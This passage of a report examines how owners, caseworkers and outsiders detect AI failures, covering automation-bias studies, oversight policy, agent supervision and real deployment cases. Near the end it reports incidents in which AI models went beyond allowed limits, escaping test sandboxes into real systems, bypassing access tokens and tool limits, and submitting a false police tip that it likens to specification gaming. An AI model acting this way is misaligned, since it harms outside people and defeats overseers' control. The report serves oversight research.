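| Model | Change without heatmap | Change with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased model highlighted features such as low bone density, which clinicians know is irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia. Yet the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the lost points of accuracy, and even that could be chance, since the real effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand both the medical picture and what the heatmap shows about the model.

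Knowing the service therefore doesn't guarantee that an owner will notice a bad output. But the study doesn't show that she would miss the same bias in a monthly report, because each clinician saw only three biased predictions, too few to reveal a rule about age. In a table of 500 predictions by age group, a claims manager or a ward manager could hardly miss that the system had predicted pneumonia for nearly everyone over 80. Somebody would have to produce that table, however, and the study didn't test whether managers would ask for it.

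Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

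Even people trained in AI may miss a system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors with such training could choose to consult a chatbot. Those whose chatbot made errors scored 14 percentage points below the control group's 84.9%, according to a newsletter by the physician Bhargav Patel. The control group's chatbot gave correct advice, so the gap includes the benefit of that advice as well as the harm from the errors.

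### Knowing that the advice is unfair

Noticing a fault is useful only if it changes what people do. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors tended to rate a chatbot's biased answers poorly, yet their own diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse after they read them, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from an AI that used both, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, the professionals followed the second AI as much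 as the first, and its advice shifted their choices against women and Italians.

Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when its recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the result as reluctance to use algorithms, not automation bias. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and rarely learned how their decisions had turned out. A system owner can help by providing that guidance and giving feedback on outcomes.

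In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people picked candidates for interview from CVs of similar quality. They chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Participants chose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes for the job 13% more often if they took a test of unconscious associations beforehand.

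Because the candidates were about equally good, following the AI on any one vacancy was not obviously a mistake. The unfairness lay in the pattern across vacancies, and each person made only four sets of choices. A manager comparing the shortlists for 200 vacancies would have seen it immediately.

Some evidence also favours human judgement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone. The lists were fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. These recruiters could search the database themselves, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of experiments where people mainly accept or reject a suggestion.

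### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that staff be able to override the machine, and others require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release.

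Green also argues that the rules do harm. If officials believe a caseworker will catch a model's errors, they may adopt one they would otherwise have rejected. When it goes wrong, the caseworker takes the blame instead of the managers who bought it. He would instead require an agency to justify the model in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before using it.

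Defenders of oversight reply that it sometimes works. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges many of the failures but sets out conditions for effective oversight, including enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The claims manager may have the right intentions and some power, but the vendor controls much of the information.

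An article in The Parliament Magazine proposes that the law require tests of human oversight. It reports that people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation and repeated use. The proposal is close to Green's demand for evidence, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Testing is difficult, however. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) says that checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments with real overseers need a lot of resources. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that proving automation bias requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which is often disputed.

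Green's first argument has much better support than his second. Many experiments show people failing to correct algorithms, but his claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse tools rests on reasoning and legal examples. One example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed a disputed risk score in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. Nobody has counted the tools that agencies would have rejected without such a rule.

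### What reaches the caseworker and what reaches the owner

Green's criticism concerns people who judge a single output as it appears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a person as "in the loop". Someone "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The caseworkers are in the loop, and the owner is mostly over it.

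| What happens | Caseworker | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| A flag makes no sense for one family | Sees it in the file | Learns of it only if someone tells her |
| The model flags delivery riders far too often | May suspect it after many cases | Can see it in a breakdown by occupation |
| The model misses an overpayment | Does not see the claim | Can find it only by ordering extra reviews |
| Caseworkers spend less time on each flag | Unlikely to notice it in herself | Can see it in the review times |
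| The assistant discourages an appeal | Might hear of it if the claimant phones | Can find it in transcripts and appeal records |

The owner's figures depend partly on her caseworkers judging claims independently of the system's flags. If they start to trust the flags and wrongly confirm another 800 claims a year, the office will record 2,000 overpayments among its 4,000 flags instead of 1,200, and precision will seem to rise from 30% to 50%. Those 800 people will receive demands for money they do not owe.

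To check, she could have someone review 50 confirmed overpayments again without seeing what the model or the first caseworker concluded. About 20 of the 50 would be correct claims. She should also make it easy for caseworkers to report a strange flag, because one unusual family won't be noticeable in a monthly total.

### Agents that take many steps

Checking becomes harder when the system is an agent that carries out a whole task. Suppose the office buys an agent that collects bank statements, applies the rules, changes payments and writes to claimants. If it takes 30 steps per claim and the office handles 160 claims a day, someone would have to approve 4,800 steps a day. At ten seconds each, that would take more than 13 hours.

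*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this kind of supervision weakens the abilities it depends on. Users who face constant requests for permission stop reading them, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The agent's plans, messages and actions arrive faster than anyone can follow. As the agent does more of the work, its supervisor loses track of the details and gets less practice at the task. The paper cites experienced programmers who trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests.

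If the vendor trains the agent on users' approvals, the approval rate becomes another proxy that the agent can learn to raise without doing better work, because a tired supervisor approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues review existing evidence and report no new experiment. Some of the evidence comes from students writing essays with a chatbot or from programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and much of the rest is about older kinds of automation. This evidence makes the decline plausible but does not show how fast it happens, or whether it would happen to a claims manager who looks at an agent's work once a week. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle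 of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out some adaptation.

Suggested remedies include requiring approval only for steps that matter, such as reducing a payment, and having caseworkers write down their own decision before they see the agent's. The owner could also track whether review times fall while approvals stay constant, or plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many her staff catch. Catching six of ten planted errors would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Catching 30 of 50 would narrow the range to roughly 45–74%. Planting errors also makes faults more common, which may keep staff alert. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to do well only on the measure.

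A vendor may offer a second AI to check the first. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in this role on 19 tasks where an assistant recommended a restaurant. The models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, even when the assistant falsely claimed to have verified them. But some also rejected correct recommendations, and did so more often when the assistant gave a longer account of its work. In the worst case, false rejections rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described only partly fixed the problem.

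The checking model always had the review that exposed each error, so the 99% figure does not apply to faults that leave no trace in the material it is given. An owner should ask the vendor how many real faults its checker misses and how many sound outputs it rejects, since a single accuracy figure can hide either problem.

### When AI suggests the answers on the form

Owners have to update their assessments while the system runs, and software is increasingly available to help. Like her caseworkers, an owner who accepts its suggestions is relying on an AI's answer that she has little time to check. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in tools for cybersecurity and data-protection assessments, which resemble AI impact assessments in form.

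Two of these tools, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, link similar questions across different sets of rules. When a user answers one question, the software copies the answer and its supporting document to the linked questions. An AI can propose further links, and in CYBER-BRIDGE it can draft answers to several similar questions for the user to accept together. In one example, a company answers "yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan. The software then enters "yes" for three more questions under three sets of rules. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers are wrong.

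Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of answers that depend on one decision as

A ≈ 1 + k(F − 1)

where F is the number of sets of rules and k is the average number of links per question. With four sets and three links, A is 10. They call this an upper bound, but the software also follows chains of links, so a long chain could produce more. Twenty questions, each linked only to its neighbours, would all receive the same answer, while the formula would give about seven.

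In the benefits office, the owner answers "yes" to a question about monitoring performance, based only on her monthly count of flags. Software of this kind could copy that "yes" to "Do you check whether the system harms claimants?", although she has never checked. Anyone reading the form later would see two reassuring answers supported by the same document.

The evidence so far concerns how the tools work, not how people use them. Kekatos and colleagues rated 13 tools, 11 of them from public information, and gave their own two the lowest scores. They also describe ways to measure the effect with real records, such as looking for favourable answers that users gave very quickly or comparing answers written with and without AI. They have not yet run these measurements, so nobody knows how often a wrong answer spreads this way. Meanwhile, an owner can write her own answer before she asks for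 a suggestion and, if the software allows it, turn off automatic copying.

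## How failures in real deployments came to light

Court cases, official inquiries, news reports and companies' own disclosures sometimes show how people found out that a real system had been failing for months, which experiments cannot show. The table compares seven cases. The fifth column names the first person on the public record to object, though someone else may have noticed earlier and kept quiet. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

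| Case | What failed | Kind | Checked beforehand | First raised by | Time taken | Could the owner have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment insurance | Software wrongly accused claimants of fraud | Fixed rules | No published check of false accusations | Claimants and their lawyers | 22 months until it stopped | Yes |
| Australia's Robodebt | Averaged incomes produced false debts | Policy and a fixed rule | Lawyers warned that it might be unlawful | Those lawyers, before launch | Nearly five years from warning to end | Yes, officials had the warning |
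| Tessa, a US health chatbot | Dieting advice for people with eating disorders | Vendor changed the system | Trial of an earlier version | An activist who tried it | Months after the change | The danger, but perhaps not the change |
| New York City's business chatbot | Advice to break city laws | Wrong answers, none of the three kinds | No published test against the law | Journalists | Five months | Yes |
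| San José's street cameras | Software learned to detect tents and lived-in vehicles | Dispute about purpose | Community assessment, unfinished | Residents, then a journalist | About eight months | Yes |
| Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model | Wrong flags fell unequally on different groups | Possibly distribution shift | Bias tests and a revision | City staff | Found during the pilot | Only in part |
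| Anthropic's false police tip | A model invented a tip about a homicide | Closest to specification gaming | List of forbidden actions | Anthropic | 72 days | Yes |

### Fixed rules in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire when the two disagreed. Claimants later sued, and a federal appeals court set out their allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and the system treated a missing reply as fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

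According to the same lawsuit, the system also spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month period. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $7,800. That averages $600 a week over the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $600 in each of the seven weeks when she earned nothing.

Anyone who manages unemployment benefits knows that claimants' wages have usually just stopped, so a manager who had been told about the averaging could have predicted this error without knowing any statistics. She could also have found it quickly after launch. Michigan's own review, published in 2017, concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system made without human involvement were wrong. At that rate, checking 20 findings would have turned up about 17 errors.

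Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were also wrong. The rate may have been lower because staff caught errors or because they handled different cases, but the agency could not rely on their involvement to prevent wrong findings.

Claimants discovered the problem when the state demanded money from them, and lawyers who represented many claimants could see a pattern. A group of claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped the automatic findings that August.

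Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar calculation, spreading a year's income over 26 fortnights, and used the result to demand repayment of benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in writing in late 2014 that this might be unlawful. The government launched the scheme in 2015 anyway and did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. It later promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

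Neither case is strictly an alignment failure. People chose a rule and software applied it; no model learned a shortcut or faced conditions that had changed since its training data was collected. The cases are still relevant to owners, because spotting a bad rule takes the same knowledge of the service as spotting a bad proxy. But bad rules are the easiest failures for an owner to foresee, since she can read a rule or have someone explain it to her. Counting these cases as alignment failures would therefore make owners look better at anticipating failures than they are.

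### Two chatbots that gave bad advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers had written its replies in advance and tested it in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk, published in 2022. Women who used the chatbot were less preoccupied with their weight and shape three and six months later than those on a waiting list.

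In May 2023, after the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) announced that it would close its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried its chatbot, Tessa. It advised her to count calories and aim for a daily deficit, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. She posted the advice on Instagram, and NEDA took Tessa down the next day.

Kate Wells reported for NPR that Cass, the company running the chatbot, had upgraded it in 2022 with a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. Cass said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about the upgrade, which it would never have approved. Either way, the trial was no longer evidence about the chatbot people were using, because the researchers had tested a version with scripted replies.

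NEDA may have had no way to foresee the update, but its staff knew better than almost anyone what a chatbot must not tell these users. The charity lacked a routine for applying that knowledge after launch. A helpline worker who asked Tessa every month how to lose weight safely would probably have seen the change long before Maxwell did.

New York City's chatbot for business owners opened to the public in October 2023. In March 2024, Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that it was giving answers that contradicted city law. According to those answers, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash.

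These answers misstated rules that the city itself enforces, but there is no evidence that the chatbot was gaming a measure, had met changed conditions or was manipulating anyone. An official who handles complaints about tips could have checked the answer about tips in a minute. After publicity exposed the failure, the city strengthened the disclaimer but kept the chatbot online, and the failure continued.

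In both cases, someone who knew the right answer could discover the failure by typing in the question, without seeing what happened to users afterwards. These cases are therefore a poor guide to whether a claims manager would notice an assistant that gave accurate answers but wore people down.

### Residents' objections in San José

In July 2023, San José's city council asked staff to test whether cameras could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove around one district, and companies used the images to train software to detect objects including potholes and dumped rubbish, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in.

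The city's privacy office expected objections and had already arranged for a community assessment. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents told the assessors they feared the city would use the detections to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether the purpose was enforcement, safety or support, and some asked why the city wasn't doing more about high rents.

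While the assessment was under way, The Guardian ran a front-page story on the pilot that raised many of the same concerns, and the public reacted fiercely. The city then dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from the pilot and refocused it on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

The software was learning to detect what the city had asked it to detect, so the residents were objecting to its purpose. Their objections are still good evidence that people without technical training can anticipate a system's consequences before it is widely deployed, since the residents needed to know only what the cameras were meant to detect.

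It is less clear that the assessment would have failed without the newspaper story. Young and Kneese conclude that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to concerns in a document, and the order of events fits that conclusion. But the city had planned to use the residents' views when deciding on wider use, and the story appeared before it had decided. Young and Kneese also belong to the team that ran the assessment. City staff told them that holding the assessment in public, or posting it earlier, could have answered some of the concerns in the article.

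The residents who took part mostly worked for immigrants' rights, and the city had separately approached groups representing homeless people. People living in their vehicles might have raised other dangers, such as what would happen to the images.

### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam is the clearest case of an owner's checks working. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to identify social assistance applications that deserved further investigation. According to its entry on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points and had learned from past cases. An employee would check each application it selected.

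Before the pilot, the city tested the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others, according to MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city changed the weight given to different past cases in training, and the revised model did better in tests. An advisory council that included benefit recipients still opposed the project.

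The city then ran the model on real applications. It had said in the register that it would decide afterwards whether the new method was better for residents. A summary of the investigation hosted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women. MIT Technology Review found that the bias had changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The system was also ineffective, and the city abandoned it.

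The correction had worked in earlier tests on past cases, but it did not hold for new applicants in the pilot. One likely reason is that the past cases came from people whom staff had chosen to investigate, who may differ from applicants as a whole. Applicants may also have changed. Nobody has established the cause, and because some groups had few applicants, chance could have played a part.

A claims manager might well have guessed that past investigations reflect past suspicions, but she could hardly have predicted that correcting a bias against men would be followed by a bias against women. Amsterdam discovered the new bias because it treated the good test results as provisional and kept the option of stopping.

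A small pilot can miss such a difference, so finding no bias in one is weak reassurance. Suppose the benefits office checks every claim in a pilot, and the model wrongly flags 15% of correct claims from men and 22% of those from women. With 100 correct claims from each group, the office would have only about a 25% chance of distinguishing the difference from luck. With 400 from each, the chance would rise to about 73%.

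Amsterdam also had advantages that a typical owner lacks. It built the model itself, had specialists to test it and spent years on the project. Like Amsterdam, the claims manager could run a pilot and decide beforehand which results would end it, but she would need an analyst to compare the groups.

Rotterdam also scored people on benefits for their risk of fraud. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that officials could have identified the model's racial and gender bias before using it, by examining its categories against the history of Dutch welfare. They write that the city discontinued the model in 2023 after an investigation by Lighthouse Reports. But Lighthouse itself says the city suspended it in 2021 after official criticism, which would mean that auditors had caught the failure before the journalists explained it. Even in a well-documented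 case, it can be hard to establish who deserves credit for catching a failure.

### How long specialists took to find their own models' mistakes

Specialist developers can also be slow to discover failures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employs people who train and study them, and it keeps detailed records of what the models do in tests. During 2026 it still learned of several serious incidents late, and sometimes because of other organisations.

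In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted its competitor Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic found three in which its Claude models had got into real outside systems (Fortune, 2026). The Claude models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet.

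Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's review missed some records because the AI agent it used to search for tests with possible internet access overlooked a set of them. Staff found the missed tests in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and the records showed a fourth break-in from January, about seven months earlier. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

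The first review missed the January incident because nobody had included the relevant records. That is a different problem from reading a record and failing to see what is wrong. A claims manager can make the same mistake on a smaller scale if she samples only website chats when half of her claimants use a phone app that stores its chats elsewhere.

An outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, found another set of incidents in its tests of a model called Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were switched off.

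The false police tip is closer to what an ordinary owner might face. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions", although they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model did the task as written rather than as the task's designers intended.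 This is close to specification gaming, although nobody has reported that submitting the form earned the model a higher score.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

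The police found the tip only when they searched their records after Anthropic's call. Their system had marked it as spam, so nobody had passed it on for investigation (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The spam filter limited the damage but also removed the best chance of an early complaint. Something similar could happen in the benefits office if the assistant sent claimants' documents to the wrong department and a clerk there deleted them.

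Someone with no training in machine learning can ask what happens if a form-filling program presses "send". A detective could have explained why an invented tip is harmful, even if it asks for nothing and names nobody. But the pages were random, so the designers had no particular police force to consult. Their list of forbidden actions also left the model free to do anything they had forgotten to include. A rule that let the model read any page but required permission to send anything would have covered police forms even if nobody had thought of them.

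Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip as one of four types of behaviour. The others were running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, bypassing a fee or an access token to reach data, and using shortened web addresses to avoid limits on a tool. The company considers the effects minimal. It suspended live internet access for its internal tests and built software that blocked all the cases it had described. This is a necessary but undemanding test, because the company knew those cases when it built the software.

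The comparison with system owners is rough, because Anthropic was running tests at enormous scale and an office with one chat assistant has much less to search. Still, Anthropic's specialists had the records and could recognise the behaviour once they saw it. Much of the delay was the time before anyone looked in the right place, and training would not shorten that time for a system owner either.

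### Who reports failures

Outsiders drew attention to several of the failures in the table. They also discovered many of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias, including cases in hiring, housing, policing and health (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Outsider Oversight*). NIST regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after an outside study, *Gender Shades*, and then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

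Raji and colleagues give several reasons why an organisation may miss its own failures. Internal reviewers tend to check what regulators and customers care about, which may not be what concerns the people a system affects. They may also concentrate on problems that are easy to measure. If their findings threaten a product, they can lose their jobs or see managers suppress the findings. In those cases the organisation has noticed the failure, and only the public hasn't.

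Outsiders have their own handicap, because they have less access to a system than its owner does. The claims manager could order a check of 50 flags tomorrow. A study of Denmark's welfare-fraud algorithms, described by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, ran from May 2022 to April 2024. A company that had developed some of the software cited confidentiality and would not discuss its contracts.

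A large collection of incidents may not be a better way to find out who notices failures first. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 of these (86%) from a monitor that gathers cases from the news and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They sorted each incident by the failure most directly involved.

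| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance or the way people relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The first row includes 398 incidents where the system violated the norms of the setting where it was used. This is encouraging for non-specialists, because a head teacher, for example, may know those norms better than an engineer does. The researchers advise treating their findings about failure types as provisional, because the people who sorted the incidents agreed only moderately with one another.

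The categories do not match the three kinds of alignment failure. The closest category to manipulation contains 146 incidents involving over-reliance or a misleadingly human design, and the closest to distribution shift contains 128 involving general unreliability. No category clearly covers specification gaming. For example, a chatbot that kept children talking because its developer rewarded long conversations would probably appear under over-reliance.

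The collection also doesn't record who first noticed each problem. Its fields cover the date, the failure, the harm and a link or summary. The date may be when the incident happened or when it became public, so readers can't calculate the delay between the two. In one case, a newspaper columnist tested Snapchat's chatbot and found that it discussed unsuitable subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In another, a US regulator took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked for them to be deleted.

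Some failures come to light without any monitoring plan. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues warn that public reports are more likely to cover sudden events with an obvious victim than harm that builds up slowly in private, such as dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion. A claimant quietly dropping an appeal is another example of harm that public reports are likely to miss.

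### Why published cases cannot give a detection rate

Owners who catch a failure early usually just fix it and have no reason to tell a journalist, so the case never reaches an incident collection. This selection effect makes the cases people can study systematically different from the ones they can't. The next table follows 1,000 imaginary failures.

| | Failures | Become public |
|---|---|---|
| Owner catches it early | 700 | 14 |
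| Owner misses it | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 74 |

These owners caught 70% of failures, yet they caught only 14 of the 74 public ones, or 19%. In general, if owners catch a share d of all failures, and a caught failure becomes public with probability a and a missed one with probability b, the share of public cases that owners caught is

da / (da + (1 − d)b)

A reader of the public record can estimate only this whole expression. If owners had caught just 190 of the 1,000 failures, and every failure had the same 7.4% chance of being publicized, the record would still contain about 14 caught failures and 60 missed ones. The same record could therefore come from owners who are good at spotting failures or very poor at it.

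Published cases are also an unreliable guide to how long failures take to discover. A failure enters the record only once someone has discovered it, so one that began last year and will take five more years to discover is missing. This makes discovery times for recent failures look shorter than they are. But a scandal that lasted for years makes a better story than a fault fixed in a week, so published cases may overrepresent long delays.

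Other failures came to light in equally varied ways. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, hospital researchers showed that the sepsis model performed poorly, and hired auditors found the mismatch in the child-welfare model. Adding these cases to the seven would not make the list more representative.

To estimate a detection rate, researchers need to count the failures that owners caught but didn't make public, as well as the ones nobody caught. An organisation can partly do this by having two people search the same records independently. Suppose a claims manager finds 20 faulty chats in a month's transcripts, an outside reviewer finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The manager found 10 of the reviewer's 15, which suggests that she catches about two-thirds of all faulty chats. The total would then be about 30, and since the two of them found 25 between them, about five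 would remain undiscovered.

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. With numbers this small, the manager's true detection rate could be from about 38% to 88%. The method also assumes that a fault the manager misses is no harder for the reviewer to find than one she catches. If both overlook chats in which the assistant is polite and accurate but discouraging, neither list will include them, and the estimate of her detection rate will be too high.

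## Dividing the assessment between owners and specialists

No one in the benefits office can complete the assessment alone. The claims manager knows how a missed deadline affects a claimant but not what the vendor rewarded the assistant for. Neither she nor the vendor can see why someone gave up an appeal. The table assigns questions about each kind of failure to the people best placed to answer them.

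| Failure | Question | Who should answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Who would count as a success without getting any help? | Owner | Past cases, with hindsight |
| | What raises the system's score, and does it do as well on cases it has never met? | Developer, then an independent tester | Experiments with planted shortcuts |
| | Did the people counted as successes get what they needed? | Claimants | Judgement |
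| Distribution shift | Which rules, forms or groups of clients are about to change? | Owner | One federal case, and judgement |
| | Which of those changes would affect the model, and how much? | Developer or analyst | Measurements in hospitals |
| | What has changed that the office has not heard about? | Claimants, employers, local charities | Judgement |
| Manipulation | What would a good caseworker have said that the assistant left out? | Owner and caseworkers | Judgement |
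| | Does the assistant steer people in ways that a few ordinary chats would not reveal? | Tester | Experiments with planted behaviours |
| | What did the claimant understand, and what did she do next? | Claimants and their advisers | Judgement |

In the federal case, FEMA, the US disaster agency, bought a model that assesses damage to buildings from aerial images. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), FEMA officials expected the model to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They had also found that it was poor at telling different types of dwelling apart. They gave the vendor feedback but kept no record of it, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might never have learned of either problem. It is unclear whether these officials had technical training, or whether accuracy did fall in new regions. Still, they anticipated a specific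 problem with new regions that an ordinary software review would probably have missed. The city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed said such reviews did not usually cover differences between training and real conditions.

Some questions need an owner and a developer together. For *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) worked with 32 agency leaders, developers, front-line workers and community advocates to write 132 questions for agencies considering an AI tool. One is a good test for gaming: if the tool improved its target perfectly, what problems would that create elsewhere? If every chat in the benefits office counted as resolved, nobody would phone, and the owner might well wonder what had happened to people with complicated claims.

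The guidebook leaves the section on data and modelling to AI practitioners. But that section includes a question about whether a recorded category has changed its meaning, for example whether "reunification" in child-welfare records has always meant returning a child to a parent. A caseworker with 20 years' service is more likely to know the answer than a data scientist, so the owner should see these questions too.

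The case for asking affected people is plausible but not backed by measurements. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024), a study of AI in policing, concludes that involving residents at the outset can help identify ethical problems before anyone builds the system. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives local governments similar advice. After launch, claimants can report problems individually. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that such reports reveal harms, but that an organisation can act on the reports only after pooling them. In the benefits office, the owner has to do the pooling because claimants can't see one another's complaints.

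### Following an output to a decision

These questions are easier to assign once the owner has drawn a diagram of what happens to each output. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes how assessors did this for a recruitment tool a municipality was considering. In their diagrams, a *site* is a piece of information, such as an application or a score, and a *channel* is the model or person that turns one piece into the next. For each channel, the assessors asked what information was available, who was responsible and what could go wrong.

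The vendor described the tool as support for recruiters, who would make the decisions. A chatbot interviewed candidates, a separate program scored each answer, and the tool ranked candidates by a weighted sum of their scores. Outside human assessors gave some of the scores instead. They read the whole interview, so a candidate's background had more opportunity to influence them. Recruiters could open every answer and score, but the screen did not show whether a person or a model had given the score. They also could not change a score, which made accepting the ranking much less work than disagreeing with it. The vendor's own risk assessment had focused on the models' accuracy and fairness and had not fully dealt with either problem.

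Brännström and colleagues then compared three ways of using the same tool for high-volume recruitment.

| Use of the tool | Effect on recruiters |
|---|---|
| Filter applicants, then discard the score | They judge the remaining candidates as before, but may not check who was filtered out |
| Show the score beside the recruiter's own assessment | They have more information, but no rule for settling disagreements |
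| Replace the video interview and produce the shortlist | They choose from a list without having seen the interviews |

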